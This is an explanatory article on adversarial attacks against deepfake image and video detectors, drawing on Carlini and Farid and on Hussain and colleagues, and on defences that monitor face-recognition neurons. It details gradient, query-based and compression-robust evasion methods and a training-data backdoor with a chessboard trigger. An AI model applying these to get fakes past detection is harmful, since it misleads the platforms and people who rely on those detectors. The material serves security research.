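# Adversarial attacks on deepfake detectors, and defences that monitor neuron activation in face recognition networks

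## Deepfake detectors, adversarial perturbations and neuron activations

A deepfake is an image, video or voice recording made or altered with AI to pass as genuine. Faces are a major category. In *Understanding the Security of Deepfake Detection*, Cao and Gong (2021) divide fake faces into face synthesis, which produces the face of a person who does not exist, and face manipulation, which changes a real person's expression or replaces one person's face with another's. A deepfake detector is a classifier that scores such material as real or fake. The most accurate detectors are neural networks and, as with neural networks in general, small, calculated changes to the input can often make them classify a fake as real.

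One proposed defence is to monitor a network's internal neurons, not just its final output, in particular those of a network trained to recognise faces. Some of these monitors are designed to detect fakes, and others to detect images altered to fool a network. Experiments are needed to test whether either kind works against an attacker who knows about it, and understanding those experiments requires some terms from image forensics, research on attacks against machine learning, and software testing.

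### What a detector takes in and puts out

Carlini and Farid (2020), in *Evading Deepfake-Image Detectors with White- and Black-Box Attacks*, write an image detector as a function f that takes an image x and returns a single number f(x), with larger numbers meaning "more likely fake". The operator picks a threshold, and every image that scores above it counts as fake. The detector receives a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels as a list of 150,528 numbers, since each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value.

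Many systems that process faces have two parts, either of which can fail. Cao and Gong call them the face extractor, which finds the face in a picture and crops it, and the face classifier, which scores the cropped image.

Two rates describe how well a detector performs at a given threshold. The true positive rate is the share of fakes that it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of genuine images that it wrongly flags. Lowering the threshold raises both. A classifier trained by Cao and Gong flagged 90% of faces altered by a method named NeuralTextures and wrongly flagged 3% of real faces. Even a low false positive rate can produce many false alarms, because most images are genuine. If one image in a thousand is fake, a false positive rate of 5% produces about 50 false alarms for each fake. Carlini and Farid use 5% in some of their tests but concede that it is high for this reason.

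Detector performance is usually summarised by the AUC, the area under a curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. The AUC equals the chance that a randomly chosen fake scores higher than a randomly chosen real image. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and one that guesses at random has an AUC of 0.5. Values below 0.5 are common under attack, and mean that the detector tends to rate fakes as more genuine than real photographs. A high AUC does not guarantee good performance at any particular threshold, because it averages over all thresholds, including ones nobody would use.

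### The adversarial perturbation

Suppose the detector gives a fake image x a high score. The attacker wants a list of changes d, one for each of the 150,528 input values, that solves this problem:

minimise f(x + d), with no pixel value changed by more than e.

The solution, or any good approximation to it, is an adversarial perturbation, and x + d is an adversarial example. The number e is the attacker's budget. If e is small enough, people see no difference between x and x + d. An attacker can instead look for the smallest d that brings the score below the threshold. Carlini and Farid use both versions of the problem.

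Limiting the change to each value is only one way to limit the size of a perturbation. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, list two other common measures of size, the number of pixels changed and the Euclidean distance between the original and perturbed images. None of these measures matches human perception exactly, but they are precise. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, argue that a claim of robustness is meaningful only if it specifies the set of allowed perturbations, and the budget e defines such a set.

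The attacker finds d using the gradient, which lists how fast the score would rise if each input value rose slightly. Trying all combinations of changes would be infeasible, but a neural network is a chain of mostly smooth operations, so calculus can give the rates for every input value at once. Backpropagation, the same procedure that developers use to train networks, computes the gradient.

The simplest attack built on the gradient is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. It ignores how steep each slope is and looks only at its sign. Every input value then moves by the full budget e in whichever direction lowers the fake score, and the attack is over after that single step. (Goodfellow and colleagues describe it as raising the network's error. For a fake image and a detector with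 two answers, that comes to the same thing.)

FGSM uses only the gradient at the starting point, but the gradient changes as the image changes. Projected gradient descent (PGD) instead takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. If a step moves a pixel value outside the budget, PGD projects it back to the edge. The attack often starts from a random point within the budget, and careful testers run it several times and keep the worst result for the model.

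To test whether PGD is close to the best that an attacker can do, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images. The runs ended in different places but at very similar levels of error, with no outliers. From this they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, though they added that isolated perturbations causing much larger errors might still exist. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) describes PGD as arguably the most widely used attack of its type. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, treats it as the standard test and notes that FGSM understates the worst case. Testing a defence only against FGSM is therefore a weak test of its robustness.

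### Why tiny changes add up

A simple linear detector shows where the attacker's advantage comes from. Suppose its score is a weighted sum of the 150,528 input values, each between 0 and 1, and the weights have an average absolute value of 0.001. Suppose also that the attacker can change each input value by at most 1/255, the smallest step an ordinary 8-bit image can record.

The best perturbation is easy to find here, because the gradient is just the list of weights. The attacker lowers every value that has a positive weight and raises every value that has a negative one. Each move reduces the score by e times the absolute weight, so with n inputs and an average absolute weight m the total is

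e × m × n = (1/255) × 0.001 × 150,528 ≈ 0.59.

Each input contributed very little to this shift. Whether 0.59 is enough to change the verdict depends on how far above the threshold the image's score started. But a budget of 4/255 would give a shift of 2.36, and doubling the image's width and height would quadruple the shift if the average weight stayed the same.

Random changes of the same size have much less effect because they mostly cancel out. If a coin toss decides whether each value goes up or down by 1/255, and the weights are of equal size, the typical shift is about 0.0015, nearly 400 times smaller than the shift from calculated changes. Goodfellow and colleagues tried to make networks more robust by training them on handwritten digits with random noise added. The networks still got 86% to 90% of FGSM images wrong, about as many as a network trained without noise.

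Real detectors are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are close enough to linear for this arithmetic to explain their weakness. The success of FGSM made the argument popular. Later evidence counts against the strong version of it. Many networks are piecewise linear, and the argument assumes that an image and its FGSM counterpart lie within the same linear piece. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that they do not, and that the FGSM direction crosses more boundaries between pieces than a random direction does. The worked example is best taken as an explanation of why an attack on a network with many inputs needs only a small change to each, rather than as a full theory of why networks fail.

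### Calculated changes and ordinary image processing

Compression, resizing, blur and random noise often alter pixels more than an attacker would risk, but an attacker computes adversarial changes from the detector itself. A detector that resists one kind of change may therefore not resist the other. The main detector that Carlini and Farid attacked had an AUC of 0.97 on its own test images and stayed above 0.94 after compression and blurring, but adversarial changes defeated it.

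The literature does not always distinguish adversarial perturbations from ordinary image processing. Wang, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2019) report that FakeSpotter, which detects fakes by monitoring neuron activations in a face recognition network, withstands four "perturbation attacks": noise, blur, compression and resizing. All four are ordinary image processing, so a reader who takes the phrase in its usual sense will wrongly conclude that the system was tested against adversarial perturbations.

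Ordinary processing can still cause failures. Cao and Gong added random noise to images from a large public deepfake collection, and at one noise level the face extractor failed to find the correct face region in at least 80% of them. Detectors can also miss fakes that have not been altered to evade them. Cao and Gong found that classifiers trained on the output of one deepfake method dropped to nearly random guessing on the output of another. Real attackers may not even use gradients. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) cites a study of a commercial detector for phishing web pages in which the evasive samples came from cropping, masking and blurring.

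### What the attacker knows

NIST sorts attacks by the attacker's knowledge. A white-box attacker has full access to the target network, including its parameters, and can compute gradients directly. Few outsiders have this access, but researchers assume it in order to study the worst case.

A black-box attacker cannot see the detector's parameters, but may be able to submit images and see its outputs. If the detector returns scores, the attacker can estimate the gradient from how they change as the image is altered. If it returns only "real" or "fake", the attacker can search along the boundary between the two labels. Recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, according to NIST.

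An attacker can also avoid querying the target by training a substitute network, computing a perturbation on it with full access, and then trying that perturbation on the target. Perturbations often carry over in this way, even between networks with different designs and training data, which is known as transfer. Transferred attacks are usually weaker than white-box ones. On a standard set of small photographs, a network that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist PGD kept 46% accuracy against white-box attacks and more than 64% against transferred ones.

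An attacker's knowledge of the defence is separate from their knowledge of the network, and it is what matters for activation monitors. Someone may have every parameter of a face recognition network and not know that a monitor is reading its neurons. Carlini and Wagner therefore test each defence against three attackers. The first doesn't know the defence exists. The second knows its type and how its builders trained it, but doesn't have the trained monitor. The third knows everything, including the parameters.

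An adaptive attack uses knowledge of the defence. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) gives the definition most later work follows, in which the attacker designs the attack after the defence has been completely specified and is limited only by the agreed threat model. If the defender then changes the defence, the attacker may design a new attack. NIST's definition of "white-box" includes adaptive attacks, but many papers use the term for access to the network alone, so it is worth checking whether the attacker in a given test was trying to defeat the defence as well as the network.

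A defence can work much better against an attacker who is unaware of it than against one who adapts to it. Carlini and Wagner rebuilt a defence in which a second network learns to tell natural images from altered ones. On handwritten digits, it caught 98% of adversarial examples from an unaware attacker. When they attacked both networks together, every attempt succeeded, and the changes to the images had to grow by only about 10%.

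An adaptive test does not necessarily settle whether a defence works. Carlini and Wagner found that the obvious choice of attacker's objective often made a defence look much stronger than it was. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen published defences whose designers had attempted adaptive evaluations. They concluded that such attacks cannot be automated and need careful tuning to each defence. A successful adaptive attack is therefore strong evidence against a defence, but a failed one is weaker evidence in its favour, and how much weaker depends on how hard the attackers tried.

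### Neurons, layers and activations

A neural network consists of layers of small computing units called neurons. Each neuron takes numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple function. The most common function, ReLU, keeps positive sums and turns negative ones into zero. The function's output is the neuron's activation for that input.

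Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) write in *DeepXplore* that the first layers of a neural network usually detect edges and colours, and the last layers combine these into features such as noses, eyes or headlights. This is a rough picture, and they warn that a single neuron does not always correspond to a feature we can name.

A face recognition network learns from photographs labelled with each person's identity. Training pushes its later layers to produce similar activations for the same person, despite changes in light, angle and expression, and different activations for different people. The network is not trained to tell whether a face is genuine, and a good face swap should produce activations similar to those for real photographs of the person whose face was inserted. The case for using such a network to detect fakes is therefore indirect. Wang and colleagues conjecture that layer-by-layer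 activation patterns may capture subtle features that help separate real faces from fake ones.

### Neuron coverage

They summarise that pattern with a method from software testing. Programmers measure code coverage, the share of a program's lines that a set of tests runs, because untested lines may hide bugs. Pei and colleagues pointed out that this measure is useless for neural networks, whose behaviour lies in learned weights. Across fifteen networks, ten random inputs ran 100% of the code but never activated more than 34% of the neurons.

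They proposed neuron coverage as a replacement. A neuron counts as active for an input if its output exceeds a chosen threshold t. The coverage of a set of inputs is the fraction of the network's neurons that at least one of the inputs activates. In their toy example, a picture of a red car activates five of eight neurons, so its coverage is 0.625.

Every layer uses the same threshold. Layers can differ in the range of their outputs, so in some measurements Pei and colleagues first rescaled each layer's outputs to run from 0 to 1. Wang and colleagues consider a single threshold "too rough" for finding fakes and give each layer its own.

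Neuron coverage was meant to measure how thoroughly a set of tests had exercised a network. Three results in the DeepXplore paper bear on whether it could also help judge a single image. The encouraging one concerns a digit-reading network with 268 neurons, of which a typical image activated about 84. Two images of the same digit shared 74 active neurons on average, while images of different digits shared 46, so which neurons are active clearly carries information about the input. However, coverage only counts the active neurons and doesn't record which ones they are.

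The second result is less encouraging for detecting altered images by neuron coverage. DeepXplore's own test inputs covered on average 34.4% more neurons than random test images and 33.2% more than adversarial images, so random and adversarial images must have covered nearly the same number. These figures describe whole sets of images, and individual images may still differ, but they are no evidence that coverage alone distinguishes adversarial images from random ones.

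To raise coverage, DeepXplore picks an inactive neuron, computes the gradient of that neuron's output with respect to the input, and changes the input until the neuron activates. Adversarial attacks can use the same method to change a network's final score, so activations are not protected from an attacker merely because they lie inside the network. However, DeepXplore permits visible changes, such as different lighting, and some neurons proved very hard to activate, so its results do not show that an attacker can set any neuron at will with changes too small to see.

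### Two jobs for an activation monitor

A monitor that reads activations can have either of two jobs. It can decide whether a face is fake, in which case it is itself a deepfake detector; FakeSpotter is of this kind. Or it can decide whether someone has altered an image to fool a network, whatever the image shows. That makes it an adversarial-example detector, and AmI, a defence that relies on selected neurons of a face recognition network, belongs here. The right answers differ:

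| Image | Is the face fake? | Has someone altered the image to fool a network? |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine photograph | No | No |
| Genuine photograph with an adversarial perturbation | No | Yes |
| Deepfake | Yes | No |
| Deepfake with an adversarial perturbation | Yes | Yes |

Good results at detecting adversarial examples are not evidence that a method can detect deepfakes, or vice versa. An adversarial-example detector is right not to flag an unperturbed deepfake, and a monitor for fakes is right not to flag a perturbed photograph of a real person.

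The attacker's task also differs. To evade a monitor that looks for fakes, the attacker only has to avoid the verdict "fake". The identity that the underlying face recognition network assigns does not matter unless the attacker also has to pass an identity check. An attacker facing an adversarial-example detector has to make the guarded network give a wrong answer without triggering the detector.

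A perturbation that achieves both aims should be harder to find than one that need only achieve the first, since only some of the perturbations that achieve the first also achieve the second. How much harder has to be tested by experiment. Carlini and Wagner combine both aims into a single function and minimise it, so the attacker still solves one problem of the kind set out above, with a more complicated f. NIST cites work showing that detecting adversarial examples is as difficult as building a network that withstands them.

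## Five attacks on one image detector: Carlini and Farid, 2020

*Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes Carlini and Farid's paper as the pioneering work on adversarial attacks against detectors of AI-generated images. Carlini and Farid's paper opens with Andrew Walz, a fictional candidate for Congress in Rhode Island whose Twitter account had been verified. A 17-year-old student had invented him and taken his portrait from thispersondoesnotexist.com, a website of faces made by the image generator StyleGAN2. One of the best detectors of the time rated the portrait 87% fake. After Carlini and Farid added a perturbation too faint to see, the same detector rated it 99% real.

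### The target

That detector comes from Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *CNN-generated images are surprisingly easy to spot... for now*. (Its first author is not the Wang of FakeSpotter.) They wanted a single detector that would work on images from any generator, including ones that did not exist yet. They started with ResNet-50, a standard network already trained to classify everyday photographs from the ImageNet collection, and trained it further on 720,000 images. Half were real photographs, and the other half came from one generator, ProGAN. ProGAN is a generative adversarial network, or GAN, which is trained to produce images that a second network cannot distinguish from real photographs. The images covered twenty subjects, such as cats, buses and sofas, and people were only one of the twenty. During training, Wang, Zhang and colleagues blurred and JPEG-compressed some of the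 images at random, so that the detector would also work on images that had undergone ordinary processing.

The detector did well on most generators that it had never seen. On a collection of 94,036 images that its makers published, it had an AUC of 0.97, which compression and blur reduced only slightly. It did less well on 2,000 portraits from a public website, half of them StyleGAN fakes. Wang, Zhang and colleagues measured an accuracy of 83.6% on these, which fell to 74.9% when they resized the pictures first. On face swaps, the accuracy at the detector's own threshold was 53.5%, barely better than chance. Carlini and Farid's attacks therefore concern images that a generator produced from scratch, and don't measure how well a specialised face-swap detector would resist attack.

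### Four attacks with full access

Carlini and Farid first took the position of a white-box attacker and tested on 10,000 randomly chosen fakes. Their smallest-change attack looks for the smallest perturbation that gets a fake past the detector, at a threshold with a 5% false positive rate. A perturbation with a Euclidean length of 0.02 let half the fakes through, and at a length of 0.1 the detector caught only 0.1% of them. (The paper calls the 50% result "chance performance", but a detector that guessed at random would catch only 5% of fakes at this threshold.)

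A perturbation of length 0.02, spread evenly over the 150,528 values of an image, changes each value by about 0.00005, or 1/76 of the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record. Saving the picture as an ordinary file rounds every value to the nearest step and erases the perturbation, which made the attack impractical.

Carlini and Farid therefore measured size by the share of pixels changed, which they minimised while letting each value change by at most one step, which they describe as flipping its lowest-order bit. Changing 1% of the pixels, or about 500 out of 50,176, was enough to get half the fakes past the detector. That rose to 71.3% of fakes with 2% of pixels changed, 89.7% with 4%, and nearly all with just under 11%. The altered images could still fool the detector after being saved as PNG or even JPEG files, though video compression is a harder test.

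The fixed-budget attack instead lowers the score as far as possible within a set limit on the changes. The AUC fell from 0.966 to 0.27 when Carlini and Farid allowed one-step changes in 40% of the pixels, and to 0.0005 when they allowed them in every pixel.

One attack defeats the detector by changing 11% of pixels, while the other changes 40% and leaves an AUC of 0.27, but these results use different measures of success. To pass the threshold, a fake only has to look less suspicious than the most suspicious 5% of real photographs. If every fake scored just below that threshold, the detector would catch none of them and its AUC would still be about 0.95.

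Both of these attacks compute a new perturbation for each image, which takes less than a tenth of a second, but Carlini and Farid wanted to avoid even that. Their universal patch is a single square of visible noise, 24 by 24 pixels or about 1% of the picture, that an attacker can paste onto any fake. They calculated the pattern to lower the average score of 5,000 fakes and then tested it on the other 10,000. The AUC fell from 0.966 to 0.085, so the pattern exploits a general weakness of the detector rather than peculiarities of particular images. People can see the patch, so it threatens automatic screening more than human review, and a platform that knew the pattern could search for it.

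The latent-space attack changes the image generator's input rather than the finished image. A generator such as StyleGAN turns lists of random numbers, called latent vectors, into an image. Carlini and Farid describe one vector as controlling broad attributes of a face, such as pose and hair, and another as controlling small details, such as freckles. They searched for a single detail vector that would make the detector classify the resulting faces as real, whatever their broad attributes. The attack reduced the detector's AUC on StyleGAN images from 0.99 to 0.17.

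The generator produces a face that the detector already misclassifies, so there is no unperturbed original to compare it with, and the budget e from the earlier definition of a perturbation does not apply. Carlini and Farid judged the faces to be as photorealistic as ordinary StyleGAN output. They show example pairs but report no test with viewers. The attacker also needs access to the generator's inner workings, and they tried the attack only on StyleGAN.

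### An attack without access to the detector

A social network or dating site would probably keep its detector private. Carlini and Farid argue that secrecy is not a valid defence, and that a defender should assume the attacker knows what type of detector is in use. To test a black-box attacker with this knowledge, they trained a substitute detector, a ResNet-18, which is a smaller network of the same family as the target. They trained it on ProGAN images and the real photographs used to train ProGAN. (The paper gives the total as one million images in one place and two million in another.) The substitute was clearly less accurate than the target, with an AUC of 0.85.

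They then computed perturbations on the substitute, changing no pixel value by more than one step. These reduced the substitute's AUC to 0.003. When Carlini and Farid gave the same images to the target, its AUC fell from 0.96 to 0.22. They call this the weakest and most realistic of their attacks.

But the experiment favoured the attacker in some ways. The substitute and the target had similar designs and were trained on fakes from the same generator and real photographs from the same source. Someone attacking a commercial detector usually wouldn't know any of this. Later work suggests that such a close match isn't essential. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) reports transferred attacks that worked even when the attacker and defender used different models and datasets. *RAID* (2025), a collection of ready-made adversarial images, also appeared to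 work against two commercial detectors, but that test used only 50 real images and 50 pairs of clean and adversarial ones, and *RAID* describes the results as preliminary.

### A second detector, and real photographs that look fake

To check that the problem was not specific to one detector, Carlini and Farid also attacked one that Frank, Eisenhofer and colleagues presented in *Leveraging Frequency Analysis for Deep Fake Image Recognition* (2020). This detector analyses an image's frequencies, which describe the image as a sum of waves ranging from broad gradations to fine detail. GANs build a large image by repeatedly enlarging a small one, which leaves grid-like traces among the frequencies. On StyleGAN faces, a simple linear classifier was 100% accurate using frequencies, but only 76% using pixels. Frank and colleagues argued that the method would remain usable because it relied on a fundamental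 property of GANs.

Carlini and Farid reduced this detector's true positive rate on ProGAN images from 99% to 0% by flipping the lowest-order bit in half of the pixels. Since the detector also names the generator, they counted an attack as successful only if the detector answered "real", not if it named the wrong generator. Frank and colleagues acknowledge the result in their paper. Their argument about GANs may still be correct, but an attacker can change the classifier's answer even if GANs leave a lasting trace in the images. Half of the pixels is a much larger share than the first detector required, but Carlini and Farid report only this one figure, so it doesn't show that the frequency detector is harder to fool.

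The attack can also make real photographs look fake, which could help someone discredit genuine evidence. Carlini and Farid made the first detector call half of a set of real photographs fake by changing just under 7% of their pixels. They were somewhat surprised that this was harder than disguising fakes, which took 1% of pixels for the same success rate. Raising the score needed to call an image fake should widen the gap, since a fake's score would have less far to fall and a real photograph's score would have further to rise. Operators would probably want a higher threshold because a 5% false positive rate produces so many false alarms.

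These figures are all from 2020, for detectors trained on GAN images. Many newer generators are diffusion models, which produce an image by gradually removing noise. *Fake or JPEG?* (Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) cites several studies in which GAN detectors did poorly on diffusion images even without an attack, so the exact numbers don't carry over to current systems. But *Adversarial Robustness of AI-Generated Image Detectors in the Real World* (Mavali, Ricker and colleagues, 2024) found that the leading detectors of that year were also highly vulnerable to attack, and tests in 2026 found the same for newer ones.

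### Why such small changes were enough

Neural networks that classify ordinary photographs are easy to fool, and this detector was even easier to fool. Carlini and Farid compared it with a network of the same design that classifies ImageNet photographs. Fooling that network took a perturbation more than 16 times as large according to one passage of their paper and roughly 10 times as large according to another.

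To find out why, they averaged the perturbations from 2,000 StyleGAN images. The average had a regular pattern that lined up with the 8-by-8-pixel blocks used in JPEG compression. They suspected, but had not confirmed, that JPEG artefacts in the training data were responsible. If the real training photographs had been JPEG-compressed and the fakes had not, the network could have learned to treat traces of compression as a sign of a real photograph. Adding a faint imitation of those traces to a fake would then be enough to make the network classify it as real.

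Later work makes this guess more plausible. Grommelt and colleagues list the real images in the Wang and Zhang collection as mostly JPEG files re-saved as PNG, and the fakes as PNG. They also showed that detectors can learn to rely on this difference. They trained a detector on another collection with the same mismatch and tested it on real photographs that had never been compressed. It correctly classified 80% of them uncompressed, 95% after light compression, and 100% after heavy compression. Compression cannot have raised accuracy by removing the traces of a generator, because these photographs never had any. *AEROBLADE* (2024) reports a clearer case, in which the file format of a detector's input determined its verdict, regardless of whether the original image was real.

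But there are also reasons to doubt Carlini and Farid's guess. Wang, Zhang and colleagues had applied random JPEG compression during training, which should have made the shortcut less useful. In *Intriguing properties of synthetic images*, Corvi, Cozzolino and colleagues (2023) found that two diffusion models copied compression traces from the photographs they learned from. If ProGAN did the same, its fakes would have had the traces too. None of these later experiments used the detector that Carlini and Farid attacked, so their guess remains unconfirmed.

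If the guess is right, better training data would make detectors less fragile but probably not secure. A perturbation 16 times as large as the one that made half the fakes pass as real would still change each value by only about a fifth of the smallest recordable step on average. A white-box attacker could therefore still easily fool a detector as robust as an ordinary ImageNet classifier.

### What a real forger could do

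Carlini and Farid mostly made changes that people cannot see, but they argue that real forgers don't have to. A forger can crop, resize or recompress a picture, which they say often lowers the true positive rate by more than ten percentage points. The detector's AUC is high even after compression and blur, but a high AUC doesn't guarantee a high true positive rate at any one threshold. They conclude that attacks with fewer constraints are likely to be even easier than theirs.

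This must be right for an attacker with the same skills and access, since the larger set of allowed changes includes all of the smaller one. But an unskilled forger may still fail. Carlini and Farid used gradients, either from the detector or from a substitute that they trained on at least a million images, and the student who invented Walz had neither. The relevant evidence for forgers like him is how well detectors work on fakes altered by ordinary image processing, where some fakes get through but many don't.

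Forgers may not need to alter a picture to evade a detector. The student could have used any convincing portrait. Carlini and Farid calculate that if a detector catches 90% of fakes, a forger who keeps uploading different faces will need ten uploads on average to get one past it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues had already conceded that a malicious user could pick out a fake that happens to pass their own detector.

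If the detector catches each fake with probability p, a forger needs an average of 1/(1 − p) uploads to get one past it, which is 10 for p = 0.9 and 100 for p = 0.99. At p = 0.9, about half of forgers would succeed within seven uploads, and about a third would still have failed after ten. These figures assume that every upload has the same independent chance of passing. In practice, a detector may catch nearly all fakes from one generator and miss many from another, so the forger's choice of generator could matter more than the number of attempts.

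The calculation also assumes that a forger can fail repeatedly without penalty. A platform could suspend any account that had three portraits in a row flagged, which would stop 73% of forgers on their first account, though some would open another. If the detector wrongly flags 5% of real photographs, and its errors are independent, an honest user who uploaded three portraits would be suspended only once in 8,000 cases. The argument is therefore strong against a detector that judges each image in isolation, but weaker if the platform also tracks who uploads them. The argument also doesn't apply to a forger who needs one specific image to pass.

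Carlini and Farid also argue that the advantage depends on who moves first. If a platform deploys a detector and forgers respond, the forgers have the advantage, because they need only one attack that works while the platform has to stop them all. If the forger publishes first, the defender can study the forger's methods and search old images for fakes. Carlini and Farid expect forgers to win over hours or days and defenders to win over months or years. They add that most of the damage on social media happens early, since a tweet gets half of its attention within minutes.

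There is some evidence that late detection can work at scale. *AI-Generated Faces in the Real World* (2024) searched 14,989,385 Twitter profile pictures for generated faces, using a method designed for images from the same website that had supplied Walz's portrait. But the researchers had a good idea of which generator to look for. A defender who doesn't know the forger's method may need much longer to learn it, and Carlini and Farid give no evidence that defenders always do. The point about tweets also applies less to profile pictures, which can support a false identity for as long as the account exists, so removing one after a month may still prevent harm.

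Carlini and Farid finally argue that a detector which a determined attacker can beat is still worth having, because it makes convincing fakes harder and slower to produce. They think it would have made things harder for the student, and since the detector rated his portrait 87% fake, it might well have stopped his first attempt. But their upload calculation suggests that he could have got past it by trying a few more faces from the same website. The extra effort is substantial only if the platform limits retries or the forger needs a particular picture. Farid continued to work on such tools. *Finding AI-Generated Faces in the Wild* (Aniano Porcile, Gindi and colleagues, 2023) describes a detector for fake profile photographs that he developed with researchers at LinkedIn.

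Carlini and Farid also warn that a weak detector can be worse than none, because a fake that passes gains credibility from having been checked. They don't measure this effect or how much a detector hinders forgers, so we can't tell from their paper which is larger. Much probably depends on what the platform does with the results. A missed fake gains little credibility if the platform only blocks flagged images, but more if it also labels the rest as genuine, as Twitter's tick did for Walz's account.

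## Attacks on video detectors that survive compression

Carlini and Farid's altered images could still fool a detector after JPEG compression, but videos on social networks usually undergo harsher compression. The platform re-encodes them with a codec, a program that shrinks video by discarding detail that viewers are unlikely to miss. Viewers are also unlikely to notice an adversarial perturbation, so compression might remove it. Researchers at the University of California San Diego, some of them working with colleagues at Facebook, tested this in 2020 and 2021.

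### The usual pipeline

Most leading video detectors of the time worked frame by frame. A face extractor, or face tracker, cropped the face from each frame, and a neural network scored it as real or fake. The detector then combined the scores of all the frames, or of a sample of them, to classify the whole video.

Neekhara, Dolhansky and colleagues point out in *Adversarial Threats to DeepFake Detection* (2021) that the best entries to Facebook's public Deepfake Detection Challenge relied on classifying single frames, ignoring motion. The winning team noted that nothing else it tried had improved its score on the public leaderboard.

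The most direct attack on a video detector is to alter the face so that the network misclassifies it. An attacker can also stop the tracker from finding the face, which leaves the network with nothing to score. If the final verdict depends on most of the frames, an attack can succeed even if a few still look suspicious.

The attacker may also be able to tamper with the detector's training data. Cao and Gong added a small chessboard pattern to 5% of a detector's training faces and labelled those faces real. The trained detector then classified every fake that carried the pattern as real. This attack requires access to the training set, which an attacker might have if the developer collects faces from social media users.

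### Attacking every frame

In *Adversarial Deepfakes*, Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues (2020) attacked the face classifier. They used 70 test videos for each of the four face manipulation methods in FaceForensics++, a public video collection. Their targets were XceptionNet, which was 92% to 98% accurate depending on the manipulation method, and MesoNet, a smaller network that was 77% to 90% accurate.

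In the white-box version, the attacker also has access to the face tracker. For each frame, the attack takes many small gradient steps to lower the network's "fake" score relative to its "real" score, without changing any pixel value by more than 16/255. It stops when the network classifies the face as real, and the attacker then pastes the altered face back into the frame.

On uncompressed video, this made XceptionNet classify 99.9% of the frames as real, and the largest change to any pixel value averaged about one step on the 8-bit scale. Hussain and colleagues then saved the same videos as MJPEG, a format that compresses each frame separately as a JPEG image. The success rate fell to 58.5% against XceptionNet, but only from 98.2% to 92.7% against MesoNet.

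The average for XceptionNet combines very different results for different manipulation methods. After compression, the attack still worked on 95% of the frames made with NeuralTextures, but on only 43% of those made with FaceSwap. If the detector classified each video by a majority of its frames, it would still catch many of the FaceSwap videos. Compression therefore gave some protection against this first attack, which is unsurprising because the attack stopped as soon as a frame crossed the boundary.

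The success rates also include frames that the detector would have missed anyway. This matters little for XceptionNet but more for MesoNet, whose accuracy on NeuralTextures videos was only 77% before any attack.

### Optimising over expected transformations

To make the perturbation survive compression, Hussain and colleagues adapted an existing method called expectation over transformation. The ordinary attack lowers the detector's score for one exact image. The new one lowers the average score over many randomly altered copies of that image. In the notation used earlier, where f is the detector's score, x the fake and d the perturbation, the attacker solves this problem:

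minimise the average of f(t(x + d)) over random transformations t, with no pixel value changed by more than e.

To see why this helps, suppose that a fake scores 1 point above the threshold and that the budget allows only one of two patterns. A fine pattern lowers the score by 3 points, but compression removes it. A coarse pattern lowers the score by 2 points with or without compression. The ordinary attack uses the fine pattern, which puts the fake 2 points below the threshold before compression but 1 point above it afterwards. If half of the random transformations also remove the fine pattern, its average effect is only 1.5 points. The new attack therefore uses the coarse pattern, which keeps the fake 1 point below the threshold both before and after compression.

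The attacker can't average over every possible transformation, so each step of the attack draws a random sample of them and averages the gradients. Hussain and colleagues used blur, random noise, small shifts, and shrinking followed by enlargement. These operations stand in for a codec because an attacker can compute gradients through them, whereas the rounding inside a codec has no useful gradient. The method therefore relies on the assumption that a perturbation that survives these operations will also survive real compression.

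The attacks largely survived compression. The table gives the share of frames that each detector classified as real, averaged over the four manipulation methods, with MJPEG as the compressed format. The query attacks, explained in the next part, work without access to the network's parameters.

| Attack | XceptionNet, uncompressed | XceptionNet, compressed | MesoNet, uncompressed | MesoNet, compressed |
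|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | 99.9% | 58.5% | 98.2% | 92.7% |
| White-box, averaged over transformations | 99.9% | 98.2% | 99.7% | 99.5% |
| By query | 94.7% | 63.7% | 85.9% | 78.2% |
| By query, averaged over transformations | 96.2% | 83.9% | 86.4% | 78.3% |

Only part of the improvement came from the averaging, because the new perturbations were also larger. Against XceptionNet, the largest change to a pixel value grew from about one step to about three out of 255, which is still very hard to see. When Hussain and colleagues compared the two white-box attacks at an equal size of about two steps, the ordinary attack succeeded on 74.7% of compressed frames and the averaged one on 85.0%. Averaging therefore added about ten percentage points at equal size, and much of the remaining gain probably came from the larger perturbation.

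Video on the internet more often uses H.264, which also exploits similarities between frames to compress them. At a very high compression level, the averaged white-box attack still succeeded on 80.4% of frames against XceptionNet and 90.5% against MesoNet, although Hussain and colleagues hadn't tuned it for H.264. But they don't report the detectors' accuracy on unperturbed fakes at that level. Heavy compression alone may have made the detectors miss some of these frames, so the figures could overstate the perturbation's effect.

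### Attacks by query, and a detector that looks at motion

In the black-box version, the attacker knows the pipeline and the face tracker but can only submit images to the network and read its scores. The attacker adds random noise patterns to a frame, checks how each one changes the score, and gives more weight to patterns that raise the "real" score. The weighted sum of the patterns approximates the gradient, and the attack then proceeds much as before.

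This worked less well and needed larger perturbations, up to the limit of 16 steps against MesoNet. Averaging over transformations raised the success rate on compressed video from 63.7% to 83.9% against XceptionNet, but made almost no difference against MesoNet.

It also took an average of 985 queries per frame, or 2,153 with the averaging. A ten-second clip at 30 frames per second has 300 frames, so attacking it would take roughly 300,000 queries, or 650,000 with the averaging. A platform could easily notice or block this many queries, unless the attacker had a private copy of the detector to query.

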